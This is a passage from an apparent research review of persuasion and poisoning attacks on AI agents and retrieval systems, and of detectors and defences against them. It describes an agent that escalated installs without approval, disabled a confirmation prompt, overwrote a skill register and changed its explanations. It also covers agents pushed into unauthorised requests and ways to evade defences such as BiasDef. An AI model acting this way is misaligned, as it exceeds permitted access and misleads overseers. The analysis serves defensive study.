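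No agent ran any of these commands, because Chen and colleagues scored only the answer. A person reading it could still have stopped there.

### An escalation without an attacker

An agent that can run commands may act on an influenced answer rather than stop at giving it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory. The main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and had unrestricted command-line access. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

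The head of the laboratory had asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately, the reviewing agent objected, and the head agreed to wait. The reviewing agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for the day's insights. The main agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent treated this as approval and began the installation in the same turn.

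Each time something failed, the agent tried a more powerful command. When the installer prompted for confirmation, the agent ran it again with the prompt disabled, which added 107 skills and overwrote the register of the 17 existing ones. It then installed a system-wide package, failed to set up a login, and tried to install more software as an administrator, but the system's permissions blocked that attempt. The head noticed and stopped the agent 12 minutes after the conversation began. The reviewing agent found the system-wide package the next day, but nobody discovered the 107 skills or the damaged register until a forensic review days later.

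Cuadros and Maiga afterwards identified six persuasive properties in the thread:

- **Authority:** the tool came from Google.
- **Role alignment:** it worked with the agent's own platform and suited the agent's duties.
- **Capability framing:** the thread promised more than 100 ready-made skills.
- **Friction reduction:** it supplied installation commands to copy and paste.
- **Social proof:** it described excitement among people who work with AI agents.
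- **Temporal momentum:** it presented adoption as urgent and inevitable.

The thread gave human readers copy-and-paste commands for installing the tool, which is hard to reconcile with Cuadros and Maiga's statement that it neither requested nor implied an installation. A tester would have to delete those commands to find out whether the rest of the thread could sway the agent without instructions.

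The incident also can't show that the thread caused the escalation, as Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without the thread. The agent had recommended the tool six hours earlier. Its guidelines were to ask when uncertain but also to be resourceful before asking, no rule covered software installation, and "continué" was ambiguous. These conditions might have been enough to cause the escalation without the thread. Cuadros and Maiga also knew the outcome when they coded the six properties, and they point out that most technology announcements have similar properties.

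The agent's explanations don't settle the matter because they changed. It first reported a technical failure caused by a missing component, and described a policy breach only when someone questioned it in a structured debrief.

A tester can replay an agent's conversation to test whether the thread's persuasive wording led it to install the tool. Each run would start from an isolated copy of the system as it was just before the thread arrived. The tester would run the conversation many times with the original thread, with a plain summary of the same facts, and with an unrelated article. Another set of runs would replace "continué" with an unmistakable request to keep talking. If the agent installed the tool just as often after reading the plain summary, the persuasive wording probably wasn't the cause.

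### Persuasion principles on web pages

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of controlled trials of persuasive text. Agents attempted 18 ordinary tasks, such as finding a deadline in an email, on copies of six websites including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. Each planted text combined one of seven principles of human persuasion with one of five methods for manipulating language models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

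Each of six models faced 630 attacks. The success rate was 13% for GPT-5, 17% for Llama 4 Maverick, 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 27% for GPT-OSS-120B, 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama's low rate may reflect incompetence more than resistance, since it completed only 22% of the tasks when there was no attack. Across all the models, 639 of the 3,780 runs reached the 35-step limit after the agent encountered the planted text, so an attack could apparently keep an agent from finishing its task even if the agent never clicked.

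Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the 948 successful attacks, such as 18.1 percent for social proof. This is easy to mistake for a success rate. Each principle appeared in 540 runs, which gives the following rates:

| Principle | What the planted text told the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Others had finished the task by taking this step | 32% |
| Consistency | The agent had always clicked here before | 31% |
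| Reciprocity | The writer would return the favour | 25% |
| Authority | An administrator's policy required the step | 24% |
| Scarcity | Access would expire soon | 24% |
| Liking | The writer appreciated the agent's help and had made it a shortcut | 21% |
| Unity | The writer and the agent shared a team and a goal | 18% |

All of these attacks combine persuasion with an instruction, rather than relying on persuasion alone. Some of the seven texts, such as the one based on liking, only hint at the click, but the manipulation method that accompanies each text includes a request, for example in numbered steps that include opening the link.

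Every text used one of the persuasion principles, so the benchmark can't show whether a request without one would have worked just as well. The differences between principles are uncertain because each appeared in only five templates. The social-proof text gave the agent a reason to think that clicking would complete its task, while the unity text mainly claimed a common purpose. That could explain part of the gap in their success rates. But the authority text also said that the agent couldn't proceed without clicking, and its success rate was only about average.

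A version closer to instruction-free manipulation would keep the button and the false claim that it reveals the information, but remove every request to click. This might still work, because in one recorded run DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that a planted button would reveal the contents of an email, and clicked it.

The form of the attack mattered more than the principle. When Korgul and colleagues tried the same 35 texts on one email task with three of the models, attacks using buttons succeeded 46 to 66 percent of the time and those using links only 6 to 9 percent. Replacing general phrases such as "the content" with terms from the agent's task also helped, raising the success rate from 3.3 to 18.6 percent on a calendar task and from 6.7 to 16.7 percent on a food-delivery site. This resembles Wan and colleagues' finding that a passage became more convincing when it addressed the question more closely.

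### Defaults and visual emphasis

The large effect of buttons suggests that an interface can steer an agent even when the wording stays the same. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Authority Drift* with tasks that required the agent to grant a permission, such as access to a photo. The agent could grant the minimum the task needed, grant something broader, or refuse. The researchers varied only how the screen presented the options, and kept the options, their descriptions and their effects the same.

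With a neutral screen, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT6-Luna chose the minimum permission in 72 to 88 percent of runs. That fell to 12 to 40 percent when the screen highlighted and preselected the broad permission. When the screen highlighted the broad permission without preselecting it, they chose the minimum in 20 to 64 percent of runs, so they weren't just leaving a default in place.

When the broad permission was highlighted and preselected, the agents still completed 98 to 100 percent of these tasks, so a tester who checked only task completion would have missed the problem. A shopping agent could buy the right kettle and also give the shop access to the user's whole address book. This attack requires control of the page's design, so a shop could use it on its own site, but someone posting a review there couldn't.

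### Agents that influence other agents

An agent may also get its evidence from another agent. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tests two social cues while keeping the facts, the requested action and the user's permissions the same. A Qwen3-4B agent had to prepare a short brief, and another agent urged it to publish the brief without the user's approval.

The clause claiming authority made no measurable difference, but the test could hardly have shown one. With or without the clause, the agent never marked an unsupported claim as verified when evidence was missing, and it made an unauthorised request in all 60 cases when approval was missing.

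Appealing to an earlier agreement had a large effect. The agent had agreed to help prepare the brief, and in one version of the message the other agent cited this as a reason to publish it. Unauthorised requests rose from 26 of 60 cases (43 percent) to 58 of 60 (97 percent). The outcome changed in 32 pairs, always towards the unauthorised request (exact McNemar p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰).

Chance can't explain that result, but the wording of the neutral message might. In the printed example, the neutral message included a request to review the proposal on its merits. The appeal replaced that sentence, so some of the increase may come from removing an invitation to think critically. With no earlier conversation, the agent made an unauthorised request in all 60 cases, which also suggests that the neutral condition was unusually protective. A third version without the reference to the agreement or the invitation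 to review would help separate the two effects.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Inter-Agent Influence*, but their results don't isolate the effect of a social cue. An agent tried to persuade an overseer to approve a proposal that broke the rules. Instructing it to persuade raised approvals by about 19 percentage points on average. Appeals to authority appeared in 87 percent of the persuasion conversations, but 57 percent also contained a false claim, although the instructions forbade making things up. The overseer also had more chances to approve than in the comparison runs, which ended at its first decision.

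### Scoring the belief, the proposal or the act

A tester can score what the agent appears to believe, what it tries to do, or what actually happens. Suppose an agent with a spending limit must order the better kettle, and a planted page contains the false claim that the Birch's switch often fails.

| Score | What the tester records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The agent says that the Birch's switch is faulty | A changed order from an agent that never repeats the claim |
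| Proposed action | The agent submits an order for the Alder | Whether the order would have gone through |
| Executed action | The shop's records show an order for the Alder | Attempts that the spending limit or a broken tool stopped |

These scores can differ completely. In Boots's test of the appeal to an earlier agreement, the agent reached a correct and supported conclusion in all 60 cases. It asked to publish without permission in 58 of them, but separate software blocked every request. The failure rate is therefore 97 percent when measured by requests, and 0 percent when measured by conclusions or by actual publication.

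A refusal in words doesn't rule out a harmful action either. Gupta (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models matched harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10 to 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a more direct contradiction, in which the model refuses in its text but carries out the forbidden action through a tool call. Both papers study harmful requests from users, so their rates don't transfer to planted pages, but their findings are a good reason not to infer an agent's actions from its answers.

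What to score depends on the purpose of the test. The agent's beliefs and proposed actions show whether a page influences the model. Executed actions give a better estimate of harm to users, if the test system has realistic permissions. A comparison of defences needs all three, because a permission check at execution can block an action without changing what the agent believes or tries to do.

Asking an agent what it believes can change what it does. If the tester asks about the Birch's switch before the agent orders, the question may prompt the agent to check the claim. A safer method is to save a copy of the conversation just before the order, let the agent act, and then ask the question in the copy.

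The tester also has to check that the agent did its job, because a low rate of unauthorised requests doesn't show that it did. In one of Boots's control conditions, the agent made an unauthorised request in only 4 of 60 cases, but it never requested the research and checks that the task required, and it marked unsupported claims as verified in 38 cases. So the kettle agent should pass only if it orders the Birch.

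## Detecting manipulative text and coordinated sources

Software can recognise a planted page and remove it before the model reads it only if the page differs measurably from ordinary text. A hidden command usually does, but the hedged page about the Birch, the one-sided page about noise and each of the three agreeing reviews may look just like honest writing when read alone.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works published up to April 2026 and describes a "signal mismatch": attackers increasingly plant fluent text that fits the collection, while many defences still search for text that looks abnormal. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 cover attacks that start by planting content, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers concentrate on vetting stored documents or tracing bad answers back to them.

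### Classifiers for orders and for optimised pages

An instruction classifier estimates whether a passage contains an instruction to the model. It is useful because commands still work on some models, but it has nothing to detect in a passage without one. For example, one commercial detector missed every review in *Voluntary Servitude* that described a false hazard.

Another kind of classifier looks for signs that a page was optimised for AI search. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,200 texts for this purpose, with 2,000 pages that they optimised in eight ways and 1,200 controls. The controls include pages that people wrote before October 2022, versions of those pages polished by a language model, and new pages that language models wrote without instructions to optimise.

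One study scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of optimised pages caught with the share of flags that are correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked directly whether each page was optimised, scored 0.776 and 0.771 on the test set, while flagging every page scores 0.770. This small gap understates how well the models detected optimised pages, because flagging everything earns a high F1 when most pages are optimised. The two models classified about 75 percent of pages correctly, compared with 63 percent for flagging everything.

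The best existing method, which counts words and word pairs, reached 0.880. But its false-alarm rate differed by 56 percentage points between AI-written and human-written controls, so it had apparently learned to recognise AI writing more than optimisation. Chu and colleagues then trained a detector on pairs of texts so that its score would rise when somebody optimised a page and stay the same when a model only polished the prose. This raised F1 from 0.862 to 0.944 on one model and cut the difference in false-alarm rates from 26 percentage points to 11.

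Even a perfect detector of this kind would identify only whether a page had been optimised, which doesn't establish whether it is deceptive. An honest kettle maker may hire the same consultant as a dishonest one, and the page that hedges the Birch's boiling time may not have been optimised at all.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens:

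perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Gibberish scores high because the model can't predict it, so a filter can discard passages above some limit. This might catch the meaningless strings that *FlippedRAG* adds to documents to raise their rank.

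In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong and colleagues used a Qwen3 model to compare the perplexity of clean and planted documents. Documents from an attack based on planted instructions stood out clearly, but the scores for the three attacks that rely on evidence and argument largely overlapped with those of clean documents. Any perplexity limit low enough to catch most of the planted documents would therefore also discard many clean ones.

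The overlap is unsurprising because language models wrote much of the planted text, and such text is easy for other language models to predict. A filter for unusually *low* perplexity would have the problem that Chu and colleagues found, because language models now write many honest pages too.

### Fact-checking

A fact-checker could catch the false story about the Birch's switch if its reference source covers kettle switches, but it could not catch a one-sided page of true statements.

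Wu and Saxena tested this on their one-sided passages with WikiCheck, a tool that compares each sentence with Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or impossible to judge. It labeled about 70 percent of the sentences in both the planted and the ordinary passages as impossible to judge. Of the rest, it labeled 73 and 79 percent of those in the planted passages as supported (one figure for each direction of the attack), but only 63 percent of those in the ordinary passages. A filter that removed passages with refuted sentences would therefore tend to remove the ordinary passages first.

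This is good evidence that the tool can't detect the attack, but it does little to show that the planted text was true. The tool checks claims against Wikipedia, yet it apparently refuted 37 percent of the sentences it could judge from the main experiment's ordinary passages, which also came from Wikipedia. Wu and Saxena point out that a claim can be valid in its context but look false in isolation.

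A more accurate checker would make fewer of these mistakes but still pass the page about kettle noise. To catch that page, it would need a list of facts that a fair page should mention, and someone would have to decide what belongs on the list.

### Attention and token influence

Some detectors look inside the model while it processes text. Attention determines how much each earlier token affects the model's processing of the next one. Xu and colleagues list one filter that checks for unusual variance in attention and another that checks for anomalies in the model's internal activity. If an attack depends on a few trigger words, those words may receive far more attention than words in ordinary text do. Wu and Saxena argue that fluent, one-sided text doesn't produce this pattern, though they didn't test these filters. False alarms also seem likely, because an honest passage that answers the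 question directly should receive a lot of attention too.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for words that strongly influence the model in several retrieved passages at once. Their detector, TRACE, measures the influence of a token on a phrase y as:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the text that the model reads, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to xᵢ. The result shows how much a tiny change in that token would change the probability of the phrase. TRACE works in two rounds:

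1. It sets y to "Yes, the answer is:" and finds the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur in enough passages, for example four out of five.
2. It sets y to each phrase it kept and measures influence again. If the same tokens are among the most influential in enough passages, it raises an alarm.

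The tests used small open models and an attack that planted five false passages per question, all supporting the same wrong answer. The system retrieved five passages per question, so the model may often have read little besides the false ones. With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88 percent of the attacks on three models and raised false alarms on 13 percent of clean questions. In 81 percent of the attacks, it also identified at least part of the attacker's answer, which could help an investigator. Other settings raised detection above 90 percent for nearly every model or lowered false alarms to about 8 percent, but no single setting did both.

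Agreement among genuine passages causes many of TRACE's false alarms. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39 percent (20 of 51 runs across the three models). In 16 of those runs, the words TRACE reported as suspicious came from the correct answer.

The method also depends on the planted passages repeating a short answer. The developers exclude single planted documents and attacks that might paraphrase the answer from its tested scope. For example, three reviews could say that the Birch's switch "failed", "stopped clicking off" and "burned out" without sharing an influential word. TRACE also ignores words from the question, so if the question names both kettles, it would never report "Alder" as the attacker's answer.

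### Unusual stances and BiasDef

A planted passage may stand out from the other retrieved passages even if its own text looks normal. GRADA, a reranker that Gong and colleagues tested, demotes passages that closely match the question but have little in common with the rest. It cut the share of questions for which a planted document reached the model from 16.4 to 6.8 percent for the instruction-based attack, and from 62.6 to 41.2 percent for *DiscourseFlip*. An instruction has little in common with the pages around it, but several planted articles on one subject resemble one another. A genuine page with an unusual finding might have less in common with the other passages than the planted articles do.

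Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, looks for an unusual stance by using the polarization score, their measure of how far a text leans to one side. It works as follows:

1. The system retrieves four times as many passages as it needs, so 20 if the model is going to read five.
2. BiasDef records each passage's similarity to the question and its polarization score.
3. It tries every possible cut-off on similarity. Each cut-off divides the passages into a less similar group, L, and a more similar group, R.
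4. For each cut-off, it estimates how the polarization scores are distributed in the two groups and calculates the difference between them, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence: KL(L ‖ R) = Σ L(y) log(L(y) / R(y)), where y runs over the possible scores.
5. It picks the cut-off with the largest divergence, discards group R, and gives the model the most relevant passages from group L.

BiasDef discards the passages that best match the question, because attackers write their passages to be retrieved and so theirs should match best. Suppose a search for whether quietness matters more than speed finds eight pages. The three closest matches are planted and all favour quietness, while the other five are mixed. The groups above and below the cut-off differ most when it falls just after the third page, so BiasDef puts it there and removes the three planted pages.

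Wu and Saxena prove that the method makes no mistakes if planted and honest passages differ in stance and every planted passage is more similar to the question than every honest one. In their data, about 10 to 12 percent of the passages planted for the Wikipedia questions didn't meet the similarity condition. A second theorem shows that the error from having few passages to compare shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5) for n passages, so a system with 20 candidates would need about 113 to halve it. A third shows that any overlap in similarity between planted and honest passages leaves some error that more data can't remove.

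In the experiments, BiasDef reduced the shift in the answer's polarization score by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6, depending on the model and dataset. It kept every planted passage out of the top five for more than 70 percent of the Wikipedia questions. When there were five or ten planted passages, they still made up about a fifth of what the model read, compared with more than 90 percent without a defence.

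These are large improvements, but Wu and Saxena measured the benefit with the same score the defence uses to choose passages. If the score doesn't detect some kind of slant, such as a hedge, neither the defence nor its evaluation will. People should also rate a sample of the answers.

BiasDef removes honest passages even when nobody is attacking. On clean questions, the share of relevant honest passages that reached the model fell from 0.64 to 0.56, a loss of one in eight. This happens because the algorithm always picks the largest divergence, however small, so it removes some passages even when there is no attack.

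This makes BiasDef risky on questions where the best evidence agrees. Its proofs assume that the stance of honest passages is unrelated to how closely they match the question. Suppose the three most relevant pages report independent tests with the same result, while the less relevant pages contain a mixture of opinions. BiasDef would treat this pattern as a sign of an attack and discard the tests.

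An attacker who knew the method could also exploit it by planting passages that match the question slightly less well than the best honest ones. The planted passages could then fall below the cut-off, and BiasDef might remove the honest ones instead. The attacker could also plant decoys that match the question best and argue the opposite side, so that BiasDef discards the decoys and keeps the pages the attacker wants the model to read.

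Wu and Saxena reply that evading BiasDef would require precise knowledge of the honest passages, which an outsider doesn't have. That is reasonable for a private document store, but on the open web the attacker can run the same search and read the results. They also argue that an attacker who moderates the slant to avoid detection will have less effect, which is probably right but doesn't rule out the decoys. They didn't test BiasDef against an attacker who knows the defence, and Xu and colleagues found that few defences of any kind had been tested this way.

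### Signs of coordination

To catch the three agreeing reviews of the Alder, a detector has to examine them together. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, did this with a real operation in China that sells visibility in AI answers. They ordered two articles about a made-up company and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for the other clients that those accounts promoted, found more accounts that named the same clients, and repeated the process. An account counted as part of the network if it showed at least one of three signals:

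- it promoted several clients;
- it shared titles with another account that promoted the same client;
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

This led to 3,755 accounts on three platforms. They had few readers, with a median of nine followers on the main platform. Even so, accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the retrievable pages that nine AI assistants cited in answer to buyers' questions, or 3.9 percent after corrections that included removing genuine news outlets.

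To check the rule, one annotator labelled a sample of 72 accounts without seeing the signals. Precision (the share of accepted accounts that belonged to the network) and recall (the share of network accounts that the rule accepted) were both 92.3 percent. The published figures and their margin of error are consistent with 60 accounts correctly accepted, five wrongly accepted, five missed and two correctly rejected. That would mean the sample had only seven unconnected accounts, too few to show how often the rule would accept one. The rule also accepted 51 genuine news outlets that carry sponsored content, and the researchers later set these outlets aside.

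Timing was some of the strongest evidence of coordination. Some pairs of accounts regularly published the same title on different platforms, and the median copy appeared 32 minutes after the original. If the dates of the copies had been drawn at random from the client's other articles, the median gap would have been 282 days.

The evidence from similar titles is harder to interpret. About 14 percent of the promotional articles had a near-identical title on another account, and Tang and colleagues compare the amount of title matching with a rate of 0.09 percent among random pairs of titles on the same topic. But an article that could match any of 1,000 other titles on its topic, with a 0.09 percent chance for each, would have a 59 percent chance of at least one match by luck.

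Tang and colleagues argue that coordination is a more lasting signal than the content of any article. The share of articles with ranking titles fell from 50 percent in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026, and the decline continued after a television broadcast exposed such services in March 2026. The number of accounts that published promotional articles each month did not fall. A detector trained on the old titles would have become much less useful within a year.

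The same methods could be adapted to websites, but the evidence varies by signal.

| Signal | What to look for | Evidence so far | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared origin | One account or owner behind pages for unrelated clients | Tested on accounts, as part of the combined rule; not on website ownership | An agency or a newspaper with many advertisers |
| Near-duplicate claims | The same title, figure or odd detail on several sites | Tested for titles only | Sites that republish a news agency's report |
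| Publication timing | Bursts of posts, or copies within minutes | Tested, as part of the combined rule | A product launch |
| Domain age | New sites with no earlier subject or audience | Proposed only | A new, honest review site |
| Citation loops | Pages that cite one another and never reach an outside source | Proposed only | Specialists who read each other's work |

Tang and colleagues tested the three account signals only in combination, so the 92.3 percent figure doesn't measure how well each works alone. Their data also suggest account age is easy to fake. They found 250 accounts with old registrations that first posted in 2024 or later, and another 69 that had resumed posting after at least a year of silence.

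To find a citation loop, software would record which page cites which and follow every chain to its end. If the chains for a claim only lead back to one another, the claim has no independent source. A chain that ends at a planted study, as in SearchGEO, is harder to catch because it isn't a loop, so somebody has to judge whether the study is real. Chen and colleagues recommend checks on provenance, independence and citation chains in SearchGEO but tested none of them. Chu and colleagues tested a related step, in which a model graded the sources that optimised pages cite. The model identified the type of source correctly 85 percent of the time, but graded each link separately and didn't look for loops.

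All of these signals are easier to detect in a large operation than in a small one. Tang and colleagues had 466,357 promotional articles to compare, while the maker of the Alder needs only three reviews. If those reviews use different words and appear weeks apart on unconnected sites, they will show almost none of the signals. An assistant that reads ten search results also lacks the publishing histories that revealed the Chinese network. Search companies and publishing platforms are much better placed to look for these signals.

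### Asking the model to check itself

Developers can also ask a model whether its own answer looks credible. Chen and colleagues tried this on the consumer technology questions in SearchGEO. Each model rated its own answers from 0 to 1, and an outside auditor, GPT-5.4-mini, rated the same answers by the same criteria.

| Result of the attack | Answers | Outside auditor | Model's own rating | Gap |
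|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 669 | 0.747 | 0.796 | 0.049 |
| Succeeded | 189 | 0.297 | 0.609 | 0.312 |

The models rated their answers slightly too high when the attack failed and much too high when it succeeded. Between the two cases, their ratings fell by 0.187 on average, while the auditor's fell by 0.450. The models' average rating for manipulated answers was 0.609, still on the credible side of the scale, so a system that withheld only answers rated below 0.5 would probably let many of them through.

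Part of the gap may arise because GPT-5.4-mini is stricter about unfamiliar products, since it almost never recommended the attacker's product in the main experiment. Having the more vulnerable models rate one another's answers would show how much of the gap comes from models rating their own answers. Either way, a model that accepted the planted evidence when writing an answer is unlikely to reject the same claims when rating it.

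A search agent has more chances to notice a problem because a later search may turn up contrary evidence. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) introduces a benchmark to test where in the process planted text takes effect and whether the agent then corrects itself.

### Why most alarms may be false

A detector can have impressive error rates and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 passage in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a detector flags 95 percent of manipulative passages and 5 percent of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 passages:

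| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Ordinary** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged passages (about 2 percent) are manipulative. For half of the flagged passages to be manipulative, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. With a second detector that has the same error rates, 27 percent of the passages flagged by both would be manipulative, but only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Two classifiers that both react to AI writing would share some of their mistakes.

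The false alarms also affect ordinary users. If an assistant reads five honest passages per question and the detector's errors are independent, the detector will flag at least one passage on 23 percent of questions.

TRACE raises one alarm per question, not per passage, but the arithmetic is similar. If 1 question in 1,000 were under attack, fewer than 1 percent of TRACE's alarms at its balanced settings would be real. Chen and colleagues, who developed TRACE, therefore recommend using it as a first screen before further checks, not to block passages by itself.

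False alarms distort estimates of how common a practice is, too. Chu and colleagues ran their detector on 10,095 pages from real search results, and it flagged 898 of them. They report this 8.9 percent as an estimate of how many pages somebody had optimised, while warning that the detector makes errors. If it caught 95 percent of optimised pages and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, the true share would be:

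(0.089 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 4.3 percent

The detector's error rates on live pages are unknown. On the benchmark, its false-alarm rates for AI-written and human-written controls differed by 10.8 points, so the higher rate was at least 10.8 percent. At that rate, false alarms alone could account for all 898 flags. The share of pages flagged rose from 7.0 percent for those modified in 2024 to 16.4 percent for those modified in 2026. That may reflect more optimisation, more AI writing that the detector mistakes for optimised text, or both.

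A detector's flags are more often right where manipulation is common. Tang and colleagues traced roughly 4 percent of cited pages to the Chinese network. If 4 percent of the passages on a subject were manipulative, 44 percent of the flags from the same 95-and-5 detector would be right. A tester should therefore estimate the share separately for each kind of question. A detector that is useful for "which kettle should I buy?" may raise almost only false alarms on questions about a company's holiday policy.

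## Reducing the influence and judging whether a defence works

When manipulative text gets past a detector, developers can still limit how much it changes the answer and how much damage a bad answer does. The measures range from a paragraph of extra instructions to software that blocks unapproved actions. Several make the system worse at answering ordinary questions.

### Defence prompts and agent frameworks

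The easiest measure to add is a set of standing instructions. Chen and colleagues repeated their SearchGEO attacks on three of the more vulnerable models after adding a defence prompt based on OWASP's guidance. The prompt set out a five-tier hierarchy of evidence and told the agent to check that websites were authentic, require two or three independent sources for a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. In a separate condition, they ran the same models inside OpenClaw with its default instructions and tools.

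| Model | Set-up | Hidden pseudo-evidence | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Authority plus citation chain | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No defence | 18.2% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | **31.4%** |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Defence prompt | 0.0% | 25.0% | 54.5% | 68.2% | **24.6%** |
| Gemini 3 Flash | OpenClaw | 2.3% | 59.1% | 63.6% | 79.5% | **34.1%** |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No defence | 0.0% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | **20.1%** |
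| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Defence prompt | 0.0% | 18.2% | 13.6% | 45.5% | **12.9%** |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenClaw | 0.0% | 11.4% | 22.7% | 40.9% | **12.9%** |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | No defence | 0.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | **17.4%** |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Defence prompt | 0.0% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 25.0% | **6.1%** |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | OpenClaw | 2.3% | 15.9% | 18.2% | 43.2% | **13.6%** |

*Attack success rate by model and set-up.*

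The prompt lowered the overall rate of successful attacks on every model, but on Gemini 3 Flash it did not reduce the total number of successes for attacks that invoke an authority. Successful attacks of all kinds on that model fell from 83 to 65. Of that drop of 18, ten came from attacks using hidden text or misleading snippets and eight from attacks using plain consensus. Forged authority had one fewer success and the citation chain had one more.

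The citation chain may still work because it seems to satisfy the prompt's rule. It supplies a study, a review and a forum post, which look like three sources unless the agent notices that the review and the post both rely on the study. The study also appears to come from an institution, so it would presumably rank high in a hierarchy of evidence. Chen and colleagues tested neither explanation. They report that no clean run recommended the attacker's product, but not whether the prompt made ordinary answers less useful.

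OpenClaw's average effect on Gemini 3 Flash was small, but the success rate of forged authority rose by 31.8 percentage points, from 12 successes in 44 to 26. The exact McNemar p-value lies between about 0.0001 and 0.03, depending on how many questions the two sets of successes share. This was the largest change among 18 comparisons of OpenClaw with the plain agent, so the true effect may be smaller. Nobody has identified which part of the framework caused the increase. OpenClaw made forged authority less successful on the other two models, so a developer can't test a model in one framework and assume that the result holds in another.

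To make this comparison, Chen and colleagues had to require the models to search. Without that requirement, Gemini 3 Flash searched in only 29 percent of OpenClaw cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in 0.3 percent. MiniMax would have appeared almost immune because it hardly ever read a planted page.

### Different kinds of resistance

The strongest models resist injection in different ways, so developers have no single defence to copy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treats coordinated pages as suspicious, while GPT-5.4-mini appears to rely on its training, which no prompt can supply for a new product.

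DeepSeek V4 Pro searched more than any other model, and the design of the test may have made this more helpful than it would be in practice. Its follow-up searches went to the live web 483 times in 308 cases, compared with 36 times for Claude and 13 for GPT-5.4-mini. Those results were always clean, but a real attacker could also plant pages for likely follow-up questions. Clean results also aren't enough by themselves, since Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the live web 175 times and still recommended the attacker's product in 25.8 percent of attacks.

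Claude's method is the most promising to imitate because it responds to the planted pages themselves, but it risks excessive suspicion. On finance questions, planted pages moved Claude's answers away from the attacker's claim by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with its clean answers. That shift could reflect a useful warning or needless caution. In the test of software add-ons, Claude rejected both legitimate and fabricated ones.

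### The cost on clean tasks

Zhan and colleagues measured this drawback for two defences in a small exploratory test with POTEMKIN. One was a perplexity filter. The other, which they call "spotlighting", was a prompt to scrutinise the text that tools return. The spotlighting in the Amazon refund tests instead put delimiters around that text.

| Defence | False-evidence attacks that succeeded | Navigation traps that succeeded | Clean tasks completed |
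|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Spotlighting | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

An agent that finishes fewer tasks also gives fewer wrong answers, so some of the apparent protection may come from failure to finish. If the perplexity filter had reduced completion under attack in the same proportion as on clean tasks, that alone would have lowered the success rate of false evidence from 41 percent to 24 percent (41 × 48/83). The observed rate was 22 percent, so the filter may have provided almost no other protection. The same calculation for spotlighting gives 27 percent, well above the observed 14 percent, which suggests that spotlighting provides protection beyond reducing completion.

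The last row is odd because adding a second defence shouldn't restore tasks that the first one prevented. Its 58 percent matches the figure Zhan and colleagues give for the perplexity filter with a looser limit, so they may have used that limit in the combined test. They don't report the number of runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Separate answers and a vote

Software can also stop one passage from affecting how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. In one version, the system counts each important word once per answer and keeps the words that appear in enough answers. The model writes its final answer from those words without seeing the passages again.

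Suppose five pages each answer the question "Does the Birch's switch often fail?", and the honest pages all answer no.

| Planted pages | Votes for "yes" | Votes for "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Correct |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Correct |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Wrong |

A single planted page cannot change the result, however persuasive it is, because it can change only one vote, but three planted pages are enough even if they are poorly written.

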